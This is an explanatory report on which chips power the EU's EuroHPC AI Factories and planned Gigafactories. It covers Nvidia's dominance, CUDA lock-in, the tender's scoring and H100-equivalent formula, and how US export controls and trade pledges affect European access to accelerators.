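# Nvidia and European chips in the EU's AI Factories and Gigafactories

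## Europe's public AI computers and the chips inside them

The European Union and its member states own some of the fastest computers in the world, and researchers and small companies can use them free of charge to train and run AI models. European public bodies operate these machines, but two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design practically all of the chips that do the AI work inside them, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures those chips. Any judgement about how far Europe depends on others has to consider separately who operates a computer, who designs its chips and who makes them, because the answers differ for almost every machine.

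The EU and participating states jointly fund and buy supercomputers and AI computing time through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a Luxembourg-based body the EU created in 2018. The European Commission, close to 40 states and three private members sit on its board. For its recent large purchases, EuroHPC JU has paid half the price from the EU budget, with the host country and its partners responsible for the other half.

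An AI Factory is a EuroHPC site that combines an AI-capable supercomputer with support for companies and researchers, such as training courses and help with preparing data. EuroHPC JU chose the first seven sites in December 2024, and further selections, including six announced in October 2025, brought the total to 19 (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Most sites are to get a new supercomputer, while a few rely on one that EuroHPC JU had already ordered. The largest should hold around 25,000 advanced AI processors each, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), which puts total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

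An AI Gigafactory would be several times larger than an AI Factory, and private investors would provide most of the money. It must reach at least 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on its size class. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, counts as 1.00. In March 2026 EuroHPC JU expected each Gigafactory to cost €4–5 billion and to draw 100 to 250 megawatts. The tender for up to seven Gigafactories closed on 12 November 2026, and none has been built yet.

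All these computers contain two kinds of processor. A CPU is a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs. It has a modest number of powerful cores and copes well with tasks in which each step depends on the last. An accelerator is less flexible but can do many calculations at once. This suits the training of neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, because thousands of simple units can work on different parts of a table at the same time. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. In Vega, a small EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, each AMD CPU has 64 cores, according to EuroHPC JU's specifications, while each Nvidia GPU has 6,912 much simpler ones, plus 432 units specialised in multiplying matrices.

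The CPU still has to send work to the accelerators, so designers pair them. Each server in Alice Recoque, a French machine now on order, will have one CPU and four GPUs. A computer with a European CPU and American GPUs does nearly all its AI work on the American chips.

### The machines in late 2026

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* lists 30,324 GPUs in EuroHPC's computers at the start of 2026, made up of Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 models and AMD's MI250X. Another 27,104 were on the way, all of them Nvidia GH200s, for JUPITER in Germany, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden. Each GH200 module combines an Nvidia CPU with one GPU of the H100 generation.

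Those three machines are now running. JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200s (EuroHPC JU, *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500*, 2026), equivalent to roughly 24,000 H100s. It still ranked fifth in the world in November 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). LISA, an extension to Italy's Leonardo, has 166 servers with eight GPUs each (EuroHPC JU, 2025) and opened in June 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA*, 2026). In total, nearly 59,000 accelerators are in service.

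| Machine | Accelerators | Number | Builder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany) | Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 | Eviden, ParTec | in service |
| Leonardo (Italy) | Nvidia, Ampere generation | 13,824, without LISA | Atos | in service |
| LUMI (Finland) | AMD MI250X | 11,912 | HPE | in service |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | Nvidia H100 | 4,480 | Eviden | in service; Nvidia upgrade ordered |
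| IT4LIA (Italy) | Nvidia GB200 | over 8,000 | Dell, E4 | ordered April 2026 |
| Alice Recoque (France) | AMD MI430X | not in the contract notice | Eviden | due 2027 |
| LUMI-AI (Finland) | AMD MI430X | not in the contract notice | Bull | due 2027 |

The vendor names in the table come from EuroHPC JU's list of its machines and its contract notices, and LUMI's documentation confirms the AMD model. LUMI's GPU count comes from HPE, the American company that built it. The MareNostrum 5 count comes from Interface's policy brief *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025). The IT4LIA figure originates with Nvidia and is taken from the analyst Harold's *European AI factories everywhere, still Nvidia*.

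LUMI is the only large machine in service with AMD accelerators, so Nvidia's share can be estimated by subtracting LUMI's GPUs from the total. Nvidia had about 61% of the GPUs at the start of the year. The 27,104 GH200s raise its share to about 79%, and LISA would change that by no more than two points, whoever made its GPUs. These percentages are accurate to within a few points, because EuroHPC JU must be using a lower count for one of the three biggest computers. Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 add up to 30,216 GPUs, which would leave 108 for all the smaller computers, but Vega alone has 240.

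Counting chips also treats an A100 as equal to the much faster H100. Adding up computing speed instead provides a rough check. On LINPACK, the test used to rank supercomputers in the TOP500, LUMI accounts for 380 of the roughly 1,950 petaflops reached by the six largest accelerated machines in the June figures. That is a little under a fifth, so both methods put Nvidia's share at about four fifths.

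Nvidia gives a higher figure, announcing in June that its technology was powering over 90% of "Europe's AI factory buildout" (NVIDIA, 2026). But it uses the term "AI factory" more loosely than the EU does. Its 35 new systems in 23 countries include Bavaria's Blue Swan, which is not one of the 19 EuroHPC sites. The 90% is a supplier's estimate for a wider market, so it doesn't measure Nvidia's share of EuroHPC's machines.

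EuroHPC's latest orders look rather different from its existing computers. Between November 2025 and August 2026 it signed contracts for Alice Recoque and six AI Factory systems. Five of the seven will use Nvidia GPUs, but the two AMD machines are the most expensive. Alice Recoque will cost €354.8 million, according to EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025), and LUMI-AI €387.8 million, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Among the Nvidia systems, EuroHPC JU (2026) budgeted €290 million for IT4LIA, and EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities* (2026) gives about €129 million for that upgrade. The other three are smaller, at €55 million for HammerHAI in Stuttgart, €29.8 million for Mimer in Linköping and €80 million for MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg, according to EuroHPC JU's notices of March, April and July 2026. The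 AMD machines account for about 56% of the seven contracts' total value. These budgets cover whole systems and their maintenance, so they are only a loose guide to the number of chips. At the end of August, ten of the 19 AI Factories had yet to sign a contract for a computer.

AMD is a feasible second supplier. LUMI has run on AMD accelerators for years, and companies have used it through the Finnish AI Factory since April 2025. Interface lists LUMI and JUPITER among the computers used to train TildeOpen, a language model with more than 30 billion parameters. The Finnish centre and its partners then chose AMD again for LUMI's successor, which will have ten times the AI capacity. Users do have to adapt programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software layer. AMD gives Europe bargaining power over prices and some protection if Nvidia cannot deliver. It offers much less protection against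 US government decisions or a disruption in Taiwan, since AMD is also American and also relies on TSMC.

Europe's public AI computers contain a fairly small stock of chips. In October 2025, Interface compared JUPITER's 24,000 modules with the 200,000 AI chips in Colossus, a computer that the American company xAI built in Memphis, and concluded that the AI Factories suit research and mid-sized models. A single Gigafactory of the smaller class would have more capacity than all the accelerators EuroHPC now has in service combined. The Gigafactory operators' purchases will therefore affect the balance between suppliers more than EuroHPC's have so far.

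### Which layers are in European hands

A supercomputer passes through many companies before anyone can use it, and Europe's position varies a good deal along the way.

Europe is weakest in designing accelerators. Every large GPU system in the table above uses Nvidia or AMD chips. The exceptions are small partitions that HammerHAI and IT4LIA will each have for inference (running trained models), with accelerators from the Dutch company Axelera AI. The CPUs are slightly more varied. Most come from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, but JUPITER's design includes a module with Rhea1, a processor from the French company SiPearl, and Alice Recoque is to have a partition with Rhea1's successor.

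The American companies Nvidia and AMD are fabless, which means they design chips and have another company manufacture them. TSMC makes their AI accelerators, mostly in Taiwan. Europe has no factory that could make an H100. Its strength in chip manufacturing is the Dutch company ASML, which supplies the lithography machines TSMC needs to print the most advanced chips.

An accelerator can only calculate as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. Each GPU in Alice Recoque will have 432 gigabytes of it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. The maker of a European GPU would still need to buy memory from them.

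Networking is more open to other suppliers. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Nvidia sells the most common solution, InfiniBand. TOP500's *MareNostrum 5 ACC* lists it for the accelerated part of the Spanish machine. EuroHPC JU has also ordered it for IT4LIA and HammerHAI, so Nvidia supplies the GPUs, the CPUs beside them and the network in those two systems. LUMI uses a network from HPE. Alice Recoque will use BXI v3, from the French company Bull, with nine links of 400 gigabits per second in each accelerated server. LUMI-AI will have networking from Finland's Nokia and storage from IBM, according to Scientific Computing World's *Europe expands AI supercomputing network with €388 million Bull contract*.

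European companies are strongest in system assembly, the work of turning chips into cooled, connected racks. Eviden, then part of the French company Atos, won the contract for JUPITER together with Germany's ParTec, according to EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023). Eviden now trades as Bull and is building LUMI-AI and Mimer. France owns it outright, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. Companies from outside Europe also supply these systems. HPE built LUMI and Arrhenius and is supplying HammerHAI. The Italian company E4 integrates Dell servers for IT4LIA and MeluXina-AI. A consortium of Spain's Telefónica and FSAS Technologies, which belongs to Japan's Fujitsu, won the contract for the MareNostrum 5 upgrade.

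European institutions operate all the computers. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre runs JUPITER, CSC runs LUMI, the university consortium CINECA runs Leonardo, and France's atomic energy commission will run Alice Recoque. Officials rely heavily on European operation when they speak of sovereignty. EuroHPC JU, for instance, presents HammerHAI as infrastructure for "European digital sovereignty" on the grounds that a German centre operates it under EU data security rules, although an American company is building it around American chips. The claim has substance because the operator decides who gets computing time, where the data stay and which law applies to them. However, the operator does not control whether Nvidia will sell the next generation of chips, at what price, or with what permission from the US government.

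The Commission estimates that Europe is "~100%" dependent on non-EU AI technology, a single figure for chips, racks and integrated systems in all European data centres, including private ones. Ceccarelli (2026), who coordinates microelectronics strategy in the Commission's digital department, presented the estimate in *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* at a July workshop for chip designers and computing centres. The presentation was meant to attract applicants to a funding programme and doesn't show how the figure was calculated. The inventory supports the figure almost exactly for accelerators. For racks and complete systems it is too high, at least among the public machines, where a French manufacturer assembled the fastest computer in Europe.

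## How software and procurement rules favour Nvidia

Software helps explain why Nvidia supplies about four fifths of the accelerators in Europe's public AI computers. Since 2007, most GPU programmers have written their code with Nvidia's CUDA, which is free but runs only on Nvidia's GPUs.

### How lock-in builds up

A programmer who wants a GPU to multiply two matrices writes a kernel, a short function that thousands of threads run at once on different pieces of the data. A CUDA kernel is C++ with Nvidia's own extensions, and Nvidia's compiler turns it into instructions for Nvidia chips. Fast kernels also depend on details of the hardware. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while the AMD GPUs in LUMI run them in groups of 64. A kernel that assumes one group size can be slow or give wrong results on the other chip.

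Most AI developers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the heavy calculations to libraries, so they never write a kernel themselves. On Nvidia chips these libraries include cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, cuDNN for common neural network operations and NCCL for moving data between GPUs. Nvidia retunes them for each new generation, so PyTorch users get most of a new chip's speed without extra work. A competitor needs a good equivalent of each library and also has to keep up with code from outside Nvidia, because researchers often optimise for the chips they already have. For example, FlashAttention-3, a fast routine for a central step in language models, came out in 2024 for Nvidia's H100 generation.

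Nvidia's hardware also makes it hard to mix brands. Nvidia connects GPUs within a server or rack through its own link, NVLink, and sells complete racks, such as the GB200 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs work almost as one. An AMD chip cannot replace one of those GPUs. A computing centre that wants both brands has to run two separate partitions, each with its own software, and employ people who understand both.

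Moving to another chip takes more than translating the code. Engineers also have to tune the new version and check that a model still trains properly, since small numerical differences can build up over a long training run. During this work, the new chips lose value. Nvidia aims to launch a new product every 12 to 18 months, according to *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026), a study for Germany's Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Six months of porting would take up a third to a half of the time between launches.

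### How well AI code moves to other chips

Moving standard work from Nvidia to AMD GPUs is now fairly easy. AMD's programming language, HIP, copies CUDA so closely that automatic tools can translate much of the code, and AMD offers its own versions of the main libraries. PyTorch accepts the same commands on both companies' GPUs, so a developer who stays within the framework may have to change very little. Custom kernels and older scientific programs take more work to move.

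Large models have already been trained on chips other than Nvidia's. TildeOpen trained partly on LUMI's AMD chips. Saari and Wu cite examples from outside Europe, including leading language models that Google trained on its own accelerators, called TPUs, and AI labs that use Amazon's chips. They also judged that AMD's newest chips were catching up with Nvidia's. The gap in rated performance is now small. In the Gigafactory tender, AMD's MI455X has a performance score of 6.80, compared with 7.27 for Nvidia's Rubin.

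These examples show that CUDA is not indispensable, but they are weaker evidence of what it would cost a small company to switch. Google designs its chips and software together and employs many specialists. LUMI is a better guide for Europe because its users are researchers and ordinary companies who get help from the computing centre. The performance scores are based on chip specifications, so they don't measure software quality.

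The think tank CEPS argued in *The EU’s (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025) that relying almost exclusively on Nvidia would not be fatal to sovereignty as long as users fully control the orchestration, meaning the software that assigns jobs to machines and manages them. It doubted that users would have this control if they developed their models with Nvidia's CUDA. It recommended buying GPUs from several suppliers and favouring open-source software that can pool them.

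The argument is right about where the problem lies, but it treats orchestration software and CUDA, the layer beneath it, as one. Centres can already control orchestration, because common tools such as Slurm and Kubernetes are open source and work with GPUs from different companies. But a European operator could control every job on its computer and still be unable to move those jobs to another chip if their code depends on CUDA. Controlling orchestration protects a centre from having an outside company run its machine, but it also needs portable code to protect it when it next buys chips.

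Saari and Wu are more worried about Nvidia's business relationships. Nvidia forms partnerships with large European companies such as Siemens and Deutsche Telekom, which create demand for its chips, and supports start-ups such as Italy's Domyn. It also works with asset managers, who then finance data centres built around its designs. Nvidia could also come between cloud companies and their customers through DGX Lepton, its marketplace for renting GPUs from many cloud companies. Saari and Wu describe how a company could train a model on a EuroHPC computer with public support, then deploy it through Lepton. They conclude that Europe's pursuit of AI sovereignty is largely replacing dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on Nvidia.

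That conclusion fits commercial clouds better than EuroHPC's own computers, where the two most expensive recent orders went to AMD. Saari and Wu also see the partnerships partly as a defence against stronger competitors. But the Gigafactories will be commercial, and their operators will choose the chips.

### The Gigafactory tender

EuroHPC JU opened the tender on 30 July 2026 with an original closing date of 12 November, but both lots (size classes) were still open in early December. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two phases for each lot.

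| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum in Phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum in Phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, Phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The minimums can be met with far fewer GPUs than their H100 figures suggest. Under the tender's scoring, about 3,400 Rubin GPUs would count as 25,000 H100s, and about 10,300 would count as 75,000. A full Gigafactory could therefore have three times JUPITER's capacity with fewer than half as many GPUs.

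Public bodies will buy computing time on these computers for five years from the day a site opens, rather than own them, and the operators will pay for construction and running costs. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of a project's IT capital cost, which covers accelerators, other computing equipment, its cooling and the initial software, but not the building. To receive the full €100 million in Phase 1, a Lot 1 project must spend at least €588 million on IT. Participating states must match the EU's contribution, so public purchases can equal at most about a third of the IT cost, unless states add more under the state aid rules. The €1 billion of EU money for Phase 1 is firm, but the other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028.

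This arrangement gives EuroHPC JU less influence over hardware than it has when it orders a supercomputer itself. It can set conditions and award points, but the winning consortia will negotiate with the chip companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm on hardware access, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

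The conditions are strictest on how a project is operated. European owners must control the company that coordinates it, the site must be in the EU, and qualified staff of the coordinator or host must run critical services from within the EU. Data from the core operations must also stay in the EU.

EuroHPC JU expects each Gigafactory to have a European-controlled software stack, including the cloud and AI layers, within four years of opening. A site can open up to 18 months after its contract is signed, so for a contract signed in 2027 the deadline could fall in 2032 or 2033, about a year before the public payments end. The stack also doesn't have to replace CUDA. EuroHPC JU lists orchestration and tools for managing models as examples of what it could include, and both can run on top of Nvidia's software.

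The procurement wording is weakest for hardware. EuroHPC JU only encourages bidders to consider European chips by Phase 2, and lets them judge whether those chips are mature and competitive enough.

### How many points European hardware can earn

EuroHPC JU will give each bid a final score out of 100, based half on quality, a quarter on scale and services, and a quarter on price.

European hardware is not scored separately but counts towards a sub-criterion called "EU added value", along with data residency, the software stack and European control of operations. This sub-criterion carries 60 of the 100 points for potential impact, which makes up 20% of the quality score. The whole sub-criterion can therefore earn at most 60 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 6 final points. Supply chain security can add up to 1.6 more, and evaluators will consider vendor lock-in there. But they will also look for letters of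 intent from major global suppliers, so a firm agreement with Nvidia could help a bid.

In practice, sovereignty will separate the bids by even less, because EuroHPC JU will reject any bid that gets fewer than 35 of the 60 points for EU added value. A bid at that minimum receives 3.5 final points and a perfect one receives 6, so two bids that pass can differ by no more than 2.5. The bid with the lowest price per unit of performance receives 25 final points and the others proportionally fewer. A bid that costs 11% more per unit of performance loses 2.5 points, which is enough to cancel the largest possible lead on EU added value. A consortium that paid much more for European chips would probably lower its chances of winning.

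The minimum means a bidder can't ignore sovereignty entirely. But a project with European operators, local data and a good software plan could plausibly pass with only American accelerators.

### How the H100-equivalent formula works

A chip's performance score affects far more points than its origin does. Scale, which EuroHPC JU measures in H100-equivalents, is worth up to 12.5 final points. The price comparison is worth 25 and divides each chip's hourly price by its performance score.

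The formula starts from the number formats a chip supports. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 and FP4 use eight and four. INT8 and INT4 are whole-number formats of the same lengths. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and developers often use them for inference. For each format, EuroHPC JU calculates a performance figure P:

P = 1 / (1/(I × BW/f) + 1/C)

C is the chip's sustained speed in that format, in operations per second. BW is its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can fetch per second, and I is a fixed number of operations per byte. The memory efficiency factor f is 0.001 by default. Dividing by it multiplies the bandwidth by 1,000, to allow roughly for chips reusing data they have already fetched. I × BW/f is the speed that the memory could sustain, while C is the speed of the arithmetic units. P is always lower than either, so a chip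 needs both fast memory and fast arithmetic to do well.

The total is the weighted sum of P over all seven formats. The chip's score is this total divided by 501.08, the official total for the H100. Calculating the total from Nvidia's specifications for the H100 gives a very close result. The calculation below uses a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and the "dense" speeds, which leave out a shortcut for matrices with many zeros. C, P and the contributions are in trillions of operations per second.

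| Format | I | Weight | C for the H100 | P | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 67 | 58 | 3 |
| FP16, BF16 | 0.25 | 0.175 each | 989 | 454 | 159 for both |
| FP8, INT8 | 0.5 | 0.1875 each | 1,979 | 907 | 340 for both |
| FP4, INT4 | 1.0 | 0.1125 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 502. The H100 gets nothing for the four-bit formats because it doesn't support them, but newer chips that do can gain a lot from them.

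A hypothetical inference chip that matches the H100's bandwidth and INT8 speed but supports no other format would have a total of 907 × 0.1875, or about 170. Its score would be 170/501.08 = 0.34, so a bidder would need about 74,000 of these chips to reach the Phase 1 minimum of 25,000. To match the H100 on price, each would have to rent for about a third as much per hour. If the chip had only a tenth of the H100's memory bandwidth, its score would drop to 0.06.

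This disadvantages specialised chips, including good ones. A company that only wants to run a finished INT8 model gains nothing from a chip's FP32 speed. But a Gigafactory also has to train models, and training usually needs the longer formats, so giving them some weight is reasonable. EuroHPC JU lets bidders emulate a missing format in software and enter the effective speed, with a justification of the method, which could raise the score above 0.34. Bidders can also mix chips, so a small European partition would not disqualify a project.

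Nvidia gains little from having its H100 as the unit of measurement. EuroHPC JU describes the chip as purely a yardstick and expects bidders to install the latest chips from any supplier. AMD's score of 6.80 is close enough to Rubin's that a modest discount would make up the difference. The formula favours large general-purpose accelerators, which for now come from American companies. EuroHPC JU's method for updating prices in Phase 2 reflects the same market, as it tracks the rental prices of one chip each from Nvidia, AMD and Google.

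### Large customers and the bids so far

Each consortium has to show that it can find enough customers to use its computer's capacity. It can earn up to 5 final points for its business model and market strategy, almost as many as for EU added value, and letters of intent from customers count as evidence. EuroHPC JU allows large "anchor customers", including the big American cloud companies, to run their share of a Gigafactory with operational autonomy. Their services may be exempt from the general sovereignty conditions, but user screening still applies to them.

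*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital policy think tank Open Future, criticises this exemption. It argues that the companies with enough demand to make a Gigafactory viable will probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The plan also relies on European demand growing later, and on European developers needing computers of this size. Open Future acknowledges that bidders must present a timetable for broadening their customer base.

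Figures from the American market support the concern about demand. Saari and Wu report that CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, got 62–77% of its $5.25 billion revenue from Microsoft contracts and computing for OpenAI. An operator with one or two customers of that size would have to install the chips they want. That would help Nvidia if the customers' software depends on CUDA, but a customer such as Google might prefer its own TPUs.

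The German industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU in March to exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud giants. The tender partly meets this demand by requiring a coordinator under European control to lead the project. American companies can still join as partners, suppliers or customers.

Interest looked strong at first, when the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest* (2025) counted non-binding proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. On 22 October 2026, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. In November, EuroHPC JU extended the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. Anyone who had already submitted a bid or a draft for either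 lot had to enter it again, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that Lot 2 now closes on 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare. Spain plans to compete in that lot with a consortium of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing. The lack of bids in October may be a poor guide to the final number, since consortia often submit close to a deadline. But the repeated extensions suggest that money and preparation are delaying the projects. The Commission still hopes to choose the winners in early 2027, and the market for Gigafactory chips remains open until then.

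## US export controls and trade terms for EU states

Almost any accelerator that a Gigafactory buys will fall under US export law. The US government does not currently limit how many AI chips EU countries can buy, but in 2025 it came within two days of imposing limits on 17 of the 27 member states. Since November 2026 it has restricted whom data centres in Europe can serve with these chips.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

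US export controls cover an Nvidia GPU bound for a European computer even if it never enters the United States. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and another company builds it into a server that ships to Europe. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. The Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes for a Chinese customer using American design software. Its sale needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

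For advanced AI chips, the rule applies to every destination. BIS kept this worldwide scope when it revised its controls in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The designer's nationality makes little difference, so a French company that designed a powerful accelerator and had TSMC make it could also need American permission to sell it to China.

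The controls still apply after the first sale. In US law, sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and handing it to a new user within the same country is an "in-country transfer". A German company that resells its GPUs could therefore need a US licence years after buying them.

If a sale requires a licence, the seller has to apply to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and wait for a decision. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips. The delay can be expensive for a computing centre, which has to commit to a building and a power supply before it knows whether its chips will arrive.

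BIS refuses nearly all export licence applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance under "case-by-case" review. In January 2026 BIS moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. This reversed three years of policy without a vote in Congress, and BIS could also tighten the terms for other countries without one.

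Most EU buyers currently need no licence for AI chips. The main exception is companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, which need one even for their EU operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this requirement in guidance in May.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips without limit. About 20 countries, including China and Russia, could not buy them. Every other country would have a national cap on the chips it could buy. The official aim was to stop China from getting chips through third countries or renting them in foreign data centres.

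The rule split the EU.

| Tier | EU countries |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted (10) | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
| Capped (17) | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |

BIS said it chose the top-tier countries based on the strength of their export controls and their agreement with US security policy. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, found these criteria hard to reconcile with the exclusion of some countries, and pointed out that the split between EU states contradicted the idea of a common European market.

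BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Each capped country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

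Buyers and governments could obtain GPUs beyond the cap in several ways. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 GPUs without a licence, and these did not count towards the national total. PISM wondered whether anything would stop people from setting up fictitious companies to place many small orders. A government could double its cap to about 100,000 by agreeing to American terms on export controls, clean energy and technology security. According to Notes from Poland (2025), "trusted national entities" could also apply for their own quota of up to 320,000 GPUs over two years, which PISM confirms was separate from the national cap.

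A Gigafactory in Poland with 100,000 H100-equivalents alone would have needed about twice the national cap. The comparison is approximate because the Gigafactory tender uses a different formula from TPP. Buying fewer but newer chips would not have helped much, since a faster chip uses more of the cap. If Poland had doubled its cap through an agreement with the US, the Gigafactory would have used all of it.

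The operator's best option would have been to apply for its own quota, which was three times as large as it needed, but the project would then have depended on the US government approving the operator. PISM reports that companies from unrestricted countries could instead place no more than 7% of their computing capacity in any one capped country. A French company would have needed about 1.4 million H100s worldwide (100,000 / 0.07) to put 100,000 in Poland.

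The caps would have mattered much less for the AI Factories. The OECD counts 19 of them in 16 member states, nine of which were in the capped tier: Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Romania and Slovenia. Most of the AI Factories' computers are small. Greece's Daedalus and Sweden's Arrhenius together have about 3,100 GH200s, so Daedalus alone would have used no more than about 6% of Greece's cap. The Gigafactory plans were more exposed. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists 18 countries that have signed the joint procurement agreement for Gigafactories, and ten of them were in the capped tier.

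The European Commission objected at once, arguing that the US should see the EU as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. In Poland, the deputy digital affairs minister Dariusz Standerski said the country was using less than 10% of its new limit. PISM estimated that Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs, mostly in universities and research centres. Standerski did not expect the cap to hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026 but called it a long-term problem. The Polish embassy in Washington asked for an explanation. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski interpreted the rule as a US message that capped countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence.

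PISM took a position between these two. It thought 50,000 advanced GPUs would be enough to train an effective model, but not enough for Polish companies to create leading ones. That seems right, since xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

The caps never applied, so they never blocked a shipment to an EU country. Companies would generally have had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The episode still showed that the US was willing to treat EU members differently from one another, and that a country's access could change within four months.

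### The $40 billion pledge

On 28 July 2025, the Commission announced plans to buy €40 billion of American AI chips as part of a trade deal with the US, according to Akin's *EU Pledges to Buy €40 Billion of US AI Chips* (2025). The deal's written framework sets the sum at $40 billion or more. The EU also agreed to align its security rules for the chips with American requirements. In return, the US promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" exports once those rules were in place.

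Pablo Chavez, a technology policy expert writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, argued that the pledge does not bind any buyer or guarantee supply. It does not specify the buyers, quantity or deadline for the chips, whereas the deal's energy purchases run through 2028. Chavez put the total money available for EuroHPC's supercomputers, the AI Factories and the Gigafactories at about $26 billion, much of it for buildings and running costs.

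The budgets have grown since then. The Commission now hopes for €30 billion of public and private money for the Gigafactories alone, but this has to pay for much more than chips. EuroHPC's seven latest contracts for computers total only about €1.3 billion. However, if purchases by commercial data centres count towards the pledge, Europe might reach $40 billion without any government changing its plans. The pledge is too vague to be much of a guide to future demand for Nvidia's chips.

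Chavez was also worried that the US security terms could include approval of each site, regular inspections and reports from European operators, which would bring back something like the old tiers. So far the US has not set up such a system for EU sites in its export rules, although it now expects data centres to investigate their customers.

Four weeks after the Commission announced its pledge, President Trump threatened countries that have digital taxes with "export restrictions on our highly protected technology and chips", as quoted in Euronews' *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (2025). He named no government, but several EU countries tax digital services. A Commission spokeswoman replied that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes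 After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025).

The US has threatened to restrict chip exports over other countries' tax policies, but it has not imposed such restrictions on the EU. The threat was unrelated to China or chip security, so an EU country could follow every American security rule and still face restrictions.

### What the letters of intent secure

In 2026 the Commission followed up the trade deal by signing letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the letters are meant to ensure that Gigafactory consortia have "seamless access" to hardware.

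A letter of intent usually records that two sides want to do business and sets out what they will negotiate. When chips are scarce, it can help the consortia by giving them a contact at the supplier and some political backing for their orders. But it does not normally reserve a fixed number of chips or set a price and delivery date. A consortium needs a purchase contract for that. Even a purchase contract cannot protect it from new export controls, because Nvidia cannot legally ship a chip without a licence once BIS requires one.

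Consortia may still choose any supplier from Europe or "likeminded countries" despite the letters. But because all three companies are American, the letters do not spread the risk of a US government decision.

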